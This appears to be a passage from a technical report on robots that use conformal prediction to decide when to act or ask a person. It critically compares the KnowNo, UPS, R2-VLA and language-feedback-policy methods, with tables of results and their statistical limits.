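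KnowNo's guarantee still holds when the motion does not match the command, because it covers only the choice of command. Asking more often could even make people less likely to notice the mismatch, since someone who has just answered a question may feel less need to watch the arm.

A mismatch is unlikely if she chooses the bowl that the arm would have taken anyway. If she chooses the other one, the command has to overcome the robot's habit, as in LIBERO-CF, and the arm may not follow it. Testing only the usual choice would miss this failure, so an engineer should test every option that the robot can offer, in the same scene.

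The wrong log entries can also spoil later training and calibration. A calibration episode should show what happens after the approved command, but if the arm took the metal bowl, the images that follow show the result of a different action. Training the low-level policy on such a recording would be worse, because it would pair the word "plastic" with a reach for metal. Someone has to compare the recordings with the commands before reusing them.

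The high-level policy may detect the mistake on its next run, since its images will show a metal bowl in the gripper. But in recordings of human operators, the labels describe what the arm actually did, so the policy has had few examples from which to learn what to output after a mismatch. It could output "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" because that command normally comes next.

For this task, a check after the grasp would be simpler than SEAL's prediction because it needs no simulator. Once the gripper has closed, software can send a real image to a vision-language model and ask which bowl the robot is holding. A wait of several seconds is acceptable at that point, since the metal bowl does no harm until it goes into the microwave. Steps that do damage at once, such as pouring milk into the wrong pan, still need a prediction or a person watching.

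The robot can also show its owner the image and say, "I'm holding this bowl. Should I put it in the microwave?" Her approval then covers both the words and the object in the gripper. The log should keep the image next to the command, so that an entry can read "approved: plastic bowl; holding: metal bowl".

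## Calibrating commands and motions together

KnowNo sets a threshold for language commands, and failure detectors set separate thresholds for motions. Using both still does not bound how often the whole task fails. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy's *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* puts commands and motions in a single set of options. Its method, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS), has the robot prepare several motions and describe the expected result of each in words. Conformal prediction then selects among the descriptions.

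### Ten imagined motions

Suppose someone asks the robot to place the bowl in the microwave. UPS would handle the grasp as follows:

1. The low-level policy generates an action chunk from the current camera images. A world model, which is a network that predicts what the cameras will show after a given motion, produces the images that should follow. The policy generates its next chunk from these imagined images, and the two take turns until the sequence covers the whole grasp.
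2. The software does this ten times in parallel, which gives ten motions with ten imagined results.
3. A vision-language model describes each result in a sentence, such as "the robot lifts the metal bowl". The software groups descriptions that mean the same thing, keeps one from each group and adds "none of the above".
4. A second vision-language model assigns a probability to each option, given the request. The options that pass the conformal threshold form the prediction set.

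If only one motion remains, the arm carries it out. If several options remain, the robot asks the person, rewrites the request to include her answer, and scores the options again. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot picks one of its motions and asks her to correct it by steering the arm with a hand controller.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the three outcomes with a robot that inserts a block into a hole:

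| Option | "the hole in the back left corner" | "my dominant-hand side hole" | "the front left hole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails to insert the block | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| inserts it into the back left hole | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| inserts it into the back right hole | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| none of the above | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the robot would act on the first request, ask "left or right?" about the second and ask for physical help with the third. KnowNo has no equivalent of the third outcome. Its list also has an entry for unlisted options, but that entry means the language model didn't generate the right plan, whereas "none" in UPS means that none of the arm's candidate motions is suitable.

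### A score that keeps every acceptable option

When a request has several acceptable answers, KnowNo calibrates on the one with the highest score. UPS uses the lowest:

> κ = 1 − min over steps i, min over y in Yᵢ* of P(y | xᵢ)

Here Yᵢ* contains every option that a person marked as acceptable at step i, and xᵢ is the request with the list of descriptions. The rest of the calibration follows KnowNo's procedure for whole episodes. For "bring me a cola", KnowNo guarantees that the set will contain the best-scoring acceptable drink at the chosen rate, while the score in UPS extends that guarantee to both Coke and Pepsi.

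Yuan and colleagues chose this score so that the robot doesn't guess at a user's unstated preference, but the score also leads it to ask unnecessary questions. Their calibration list, in the appendix to *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, includes the request "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable". They class it as ambiguous because both bins are acceptable. The ideal robot therefore asks which bin to use, which may irritate a user who has just said "any bin".

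The score also makes the threshold depend on the ambiguous cases. If two options are acceptable, the less likely one can't have a probability above 0.5, so an ambiguous case has a nonconformity score of at least 0.5. In the appendix, all but three of the ambiguous calibration cases scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and nearly all the others scored below 0.5. Half of the 80 calibration requests were ambiguous. For a target of 85%, q̂ is the 69th smallest of the 80 scores, which falls among the ambiguous cases, so the minimum probability for an option to stay in the set is between 0.3 and 0.5.

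Suppose that only 8 of a household's 80 calibration requests are ambiguous and that all the clear ones score below 0.5. The 69th smallest score then belongs to a clear request, so an option needs a probability above 0.5 to stay. Two options can't both be above 0.5, so the robot would never ask which bowl its owner meant. It would still meet its 85% target, because only a tenth of the requests are ambiguous. An engineer can prevent this by computing the threshold from the ambiguous cases alone, but the robot would then ask more questions about clear requests.

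### Scoring possible intents

A vision-language model that has to choose from a list tends to pick something on it. If all ten motions put the block in the right-hand hole, Yuan and colleagues found that the model strongly favoured that option, even when the user might be left-handed. They therefore have the model list what the user could have meant, estimate how likely each meaning is, and score the options separately for each:

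> P(option | descriptions, request) = Σ over θ of P(option | descriptions, θ) × P(θ | request)

Each θ is one possible intent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all ten motions lift the metal bowl and that the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the user wanting the plastic one. If she wants plastic, "none of the above" should get 0.95 and the metal bowl 0.05. If she wants metal, the two values swap. The totals are

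> lifts the metal bowl: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41
>
> none of the above: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

With a threshold of 0.3, both options remain, so the robot asks the user. If she answers "plastic", the probability of "none" rises to 0.95, and the robot asks for physical help instead of lifting the wrong bowl.

The model writes these probabilities out as text. Yuan and colleagues also tried the model's internal probabilities for the option letters, which KnowNo used, but these were often biased towards certain options. On the simulated task, no method that used them reached the target coverage without asking too often. Having the model reason step by step before scoring the options didn't solve the problem, because it then tended to find ambiguity everywhere, and some versions asked about nearly every request.

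### Forty test cases

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on three tasks. A real arm put a cup into one of two bins, labelled "clean" and "dirty", or inserted a block into one of two holes. A simulated arm placed a square nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right. Each task had 80 calibration cases and 40 test cases, half of them ambiguous, and a coverage target of 85%.

These are the success rates, with clear requests before the slash and ambiguous ones after it:

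| Method | Cup | Block | Nut (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| arm's policy alone | 35% / 35% | 30% / 30% | 45% / 25% |
| model picks a motion, no calibration | 80% / 50% | 65% / 40% | 65% / 25% |
| UPS with questions | 85% / 65% | 70% / 55% | 60% / 55% |
| UPS after training on corrections | 90% / 80% | 75% / 70% | 70% / 65% |

Choosing among ten motions accounts for most of the improvement on clear requests. The calibrated questions help mainly with ambiguous requests, where they add 15 percentage points on both real tasks. But each figure comes from 20 trials, so 15 points is a difference of three trials. Even with all 40 cases together, a measured rate of 85% has a margin of error of about ±11 points, too wide to confirm the 85% guarantee. The test instructions on the real robot also came from the calibration list, so those trials used new motions but no new wording.

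One row of the appendix's more detailed results contradicts the published chart. For ambiguous requests in simulation, the uncalibrated method's success rate is 25% in the chart but 0% in the appendix, so UPS improves it by either 30 or 55 points. The paper's introduction gives 30, which fits the chart. The appendix also reports that for 5 of the 20 clear test requests on hardware, none of the motions achieved the placement. That would limit success to 75%, yet the cup robot reached 85% before any retraining. The count may belong to the block task, or the robot may have generated new motions for the trials.

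The breakdown for the cup task agrees with the chart and shows what the robot did when it didn't succeed. On ambiguous requests, the uncalibrated method carried out a wrong motion in 40% of trials. With UPS this fell to 10%, and in another 25% the robot correctly asked for help. After training on the corrections, it no longer asked for physical help, but its wrong motions rose to 20%. This increase, from two trials to four, could be chance, but it could also mean that the retrained robot sometimes acted where it would previously have asked.

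Yuan and colleagues treat the final average success rate of 85% on the cup task as support for their guarantee. But the guarantee counts a justified request for help as correct, and the success rate does not. If justified requests count as correct, the robot was right in 90% of trials before retraining and 85% after.

They also measured human effort as the share of time steps in which a person intervened. On the cup task, this was 0.06 for UPS, 0.10 when a person watched and intervened at will, and 0.16 when the robot asked because several copies of its policy disagreed. In the same order, the rates were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.26 on the block task, and 0.058, 0.20 and 0.27 in simulation. A question counts as one time step however long the person takes to answer, which favours a robot that talks. The measure also leaves out the attention of a person who watches without intervening, which favours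 the method where a person intervenes at will.

### When the imagined result is wrong

The coverage guarantee for UPS assumes that the world model predicts every outcome correctly and that the descriptions are accurate and complete. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they attribute the lower success rates for the block and the nut to precise contact being hard to predict. In simulation, the world model uses 64-by-64-pixel images, in which a nut that has just missed its peg may look much like one that has landed on it.

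Generating more motions can make such errors worse. Suppose the arm can't pick up the plastic bowl, and all ten motions would miss it. If the software wrongly describes 5% of failed grasps as successful, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten gets a false description is

> 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

A single false description is enough to put "lifts the plastic bowl" on the list. The second model has no information that contradicts the description, so it will probably give that option a high probability and "none of the above" a low one. The robot would then try a motion that fails, when it should have asked for help, in about 40% of these cases with ten motions and in 5% with one.

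Calibration can't correct this if people label the options by their descriptions, because the false description is the right answer to the question the model received. Engineers could instead label each option by what happens when the arm performs the motion. A false description would then give the correct option a low score and lower the threshold. But the engineers would have to return the bowls to the same position and run every candidate motion, up to ten times for each calibration step.

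### Adding subtask commands

The robots in these experiments didn't have subtask commands. Their low-level policy was a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them into a motion. Its only inputs were the camera images and the state of the arm, so the request affected only the choice among finished motions. People had demonstrated both bins and both holes, so the ten sampled motions could cover both options without any instruction.

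UPS therefore reverses the order used in Hi Robot by starting with the motion and then describing it in words. This helps the person who answers the question. When a person approves "pick up the plastic bowl" in Hi Robot, the arm may still reach for the metal one. In UPS, the sentence is already tied to a particular motion, so the remaining risk is that the prediction or the description is wrong.

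Yuan and colleagues note that a VLA could replace the diffusion policy, but a hierarchical VLA wouldn't offer the same variety. After the command "pick up the plastic bowl", most of the ten motions should go to the plastic bowl, and the metal one would hardly appear on the list even if the user had meant it. An engineer could instead generate several motions for each of the two or three most likely commands. If the description "lifts the metal bowl" appeared under the command for the plastic one, the software could discard that motion before asking the user anything. The SEAL method from *Do What You Say* filters motions in a similar way but has no calibrated rule for asking a person. Nobody appears to have tested the combination, which would need new calibration because its options would come from a different process.

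### Counting failures over whole tasks

Engineers can avoid relying on imagined results by letting the robot finish its tasks and counting how many fail. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for asking this way in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their system, R2-VLA, gives the VLA four moments from expert demonstrations that look similar to the current scene. A small network uses the VLA's internal features to predict how far the VLA's next action chunk will be from the expert's. If the predicted distance exceeds the threshold λ, the robot asks an expert for the action.

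They choose λ in four steps:

1. They pick ten candidate thresholds.
2. With each candidate, the robot carries out N calibration tasks from start to finish, including its requests for help. F is the number of tasks that fail.
3. For each candidate they compute p = P(B ≤ F), where B is the number of failures that would occur in N tasks if the true failure rate were exactly ε.
4. They keep the candidates for which p is at most δ/10 and use the one that asked least often.

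With probability 1 − δ, the chosen threshold keeps the failure rate for whole tasks at or below ε. Liu and colleagues set δ to 0.05 and divide it by ten, because testing ten candidate thresholds gives ten chances for a bad one to pass by luck. Each candidate needs its own runs, since asking for help changes what the robot does afterwards.

A failed task counts whatever the cause. Dropping the bowl counts, and so does putting the wrong bowl in the microwave, if the success check can tell the bowls apart. KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover either of these failures.

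The test is strict enough that, with ε at 10%, a robot that completes 50 tasks without failure narrowly misses the limit of 0.005, because its p is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.0052. For a success target of 85%, each candidate needs at least 33 runs without a failure, or more if some fail.

Liu and colleagues tested three VLAs on four groups of simulated LIBERO tasks:

| VLA | Success without help | Success with help | Share of decisions at which it asked |
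|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| π0-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |

The targets ranged from 35% to 80%, and the robots met them in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task group. The timing of the questions mattered, since π0-FAST succeeded in only 65.5% of tasks when it asked equally often but at random moments.

The margins are surprisingly small for such a strict test. Liu and colleagues reserved 200 demonstrations per task group for calibration. If they calibrated on 200 runs, a threshold could pass at an 80% target only with 25 or fewer failures, a success rate of at least 87.5%. In the test runs, π0-FAST reached 79% to 83% on the three groups with that target. The calibration runs probably went better than the test runs, perhaps because their starting scenes were easier. The guarantee assumes that both sets of runs come from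 the same distribution.

The "expert" was another trained policy, which supplied the next action chunk as numbers. A kitchen's owner would have to take over the arm to answer such a request, and at π0-FAST's average request rate she would control it for about half of the decisions. On the longest tasks, π0-FAST triggered a request at 66% of its decisions but completed only 42.7% of the tasks.

The same test would work for questions about commands. An engineer could try ten thresholds for the command scores, have people answer the robot's questions, and count the tasks that fail. Testing all ten thresholds on 200 ten-minute tasks each would take 333 hours of robot time, while testing a single threshold chosen in advance would take 33 hours. KnowNo's kitchen arm carried out only 87% of correct plans, so almost certainly no threshold would pass with a success target of 90%.

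R2-VLA also stores the expert's corrections and uses them as examples in later tasks. This changes the VLA's behaviour even though its weights stay the same, so Liu and colleagues repeat the calibration with new runs after each update. A household robot that stores its owner's corrections would also need to be recalibrated with new runs after each update.

### Finding words the arm responds to

The arm may be able to do a task but respond badly to the usual command for it. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a second model to give it better commands. This model, the language feedback policy, receives the current images and the user's instruction and outputs a new command each time the VLA plans its next motion. In this report's terms it is a high-level policy, and it learns from how well the arm carries out its commands.

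Its training starts with 50 videos per task of the VLA at work, which a vision-language model captions step by step. The language feedback policy first learns to produce such captions as commands. GPT-5.4 then writes 16 variations of a whole sequence of commands, changing the verbs, the names of objects and the phrasing. The robot tries each variation, and Jeong and colleagues measure

> improvement = success rate with the new commands − success rate with the original instruction

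The policy is trained on the best sequences. In one test, a person took a green cube back out of the blue basket after the robot had put it there. The VLA alone picked the cube up again but placed it in the orange basket. With the language feedback policy, the command became "Put the green block in the blue bin", and the robot recovered. In simulation, 75.0% of runs succeeded when commands changed during the task, compared with 71.3% when the software reworded the instruction only once.

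Rewording an instruction can also do harm, especially in unfamiliar scenes. Jeong and colleagues therefore train another small model that uses the first image and the instruction to predict how much rewording will help. If the prediction is below a threshold, the robot keeps the original instruction. Conformal prediction sets this threshold using only calibration cases in which rewording lowered the success rate. This limits how often the robot rewords in new cases where doing so would do harm, just as a failure detector's threshold limits false alarms.

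The first row for each setting shows the rule that rewords whenever the predicted improvement is at least zero:

| Setting | Rule | Rewords when harmful | Rewords when not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicted improvement of at least zero | 38.9% | 70.2% |
| Simulation | calibrated, limit of 10% | 9.3% | 67.8% |
| Real robot | predicted improvement of at least zero | 61.1% | 100% |
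| Real robot | calibrated, limit of 10% | 2.2% | 99.6% |

Calibration prevented most of the harmful rewording but little of the useful rewording. It raised overall success in simulation only slightly, from 74.96% to 75.96%, compared with 70.93% when the robot always reworded. The real-robot figures are consistent with 360 runs, 90 of them in harmful situations. With 30 runs per situation, those 90 would come from only three situations, so the 2.2% rate may not hold in other harmful situations.

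The limit applies to harm relative to the original command. If the VLA fails with that command 90% of the time, the robot may keep it, fail as often as before and still satisfy the guarantee. It never asks a person. An engineer could have the robot ask when it keeps the original command, but the predicted improvement alone couldn't determine when to ask, since a low value can mean either that the original command works well or that no wording helps.

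Rewording also complicates human approval, because a person may approve "pick up the plastic bowl" while the arm receives a different sentence. GPT-5.4 was instructed to preserve the task's meaning, but the search picks whichever wording succeeds most often. If the VLA had learned the wrong colour for an object, the winning command might well name that colour. The robot should probably show the person the plain command and log both versions.

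### Three guarantees and their costs

| | UPS | R2-VLA | Language feedback policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | descriptions of ten imagined motions, plus "none" | the VLA's next action or the expert's | reworded commands or the original instruction |
| What the guarantee limits | sets that lack an acceptable option | failed tasks | rewording that lowers the success rate |
| What the person provides | an answer in words or a physical correction | the next action | nothing |
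| Extra work at run time | ten imagined motions and at least 13 model queries per phase | a search for similar demonstrations and a small network per decision | a 4-billion-parameter model each time the VLA plans |

UPS needs 13 queries per phase, ten for descriptions and three about intents and options. The cup task has two phases, so it needs at least 26 queries before any question to the user. R2-VLA needs much less computation at each step but far more help. Its calibration requires the robot to complete every task under every candidate threshold.

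For a household robot that talks to its owner, UPS asks the most suitable questions and R2-VLA has the most useful guarantee. An engineer could combine them by running whole tasks with UPS and choosing its threshold based on how many fail. The threshold would then account for world-model errors that cause tasks to fail. The guarantee would only require the errors in the owner's kitchen to resemble those in the calibration runs, and would no longer require every imagined result to be correct.

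### A VLA's own confidence

A robot without a language step can use its VLA's confidence in its actions. Yuan and colleagues cite *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) for measuring uncertainty at the action level. A confidence value is calibrated if it matches the observed success rate. If a VLA's confidence was 0.9 on each of 100 past tasks but it completed only 70, software could lower the value to 0.7 for similar cases.

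This correction brings the robot's confidence closer to its actual success rate, but it doesn't help the robot tell the 70 successes from the 30 failures. To do that, confidence must be higher before successes than before failures, and the evidence that this happens is mixed. In the experiments for *SAFE*, the probabilities of a VLA's action tokens barely predicted success on new tasks. One reason, according to Yuan and colleagues, is that a robot may be unsure which of several grasps to use on a cup when all of them would work.

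Liu and colleagues tested a related signal, the entropy of the VLA's action distribution, with the same calibration on whole tasks. With π0-FAST, the robot succeeded 70.2% of the time using entropy and asked for help at 59.1% of its decisions. Using their learned predictor, it succeeded 72.0% of the time and asked at 49.0%. With MiniVLA, entropy gave 58.8% success with requests at 34.0% of decisions, and the learned predictor gave 62.8% with requests at 20.8%. Both VLAs did better with entropy-triggered help than without help, but entropy was a less efficient guide than the learned predictor to when help was needed.

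The robot also can't work out what to ask from a low confidence value alone, because the value could mean that the request is ambiguous, the bowl is slippery or the camera is blocked. Some systems respond to low confidence without asking a person. Liu and colleagues describe one, ReconVLA, that generates several actions and carries out the least uncertain, and another that can pause to look again or switch to a fallback plan. Those are sensible responses to a blocked camera, but looking at the counter again won't show the robot which bowl its owner meant.
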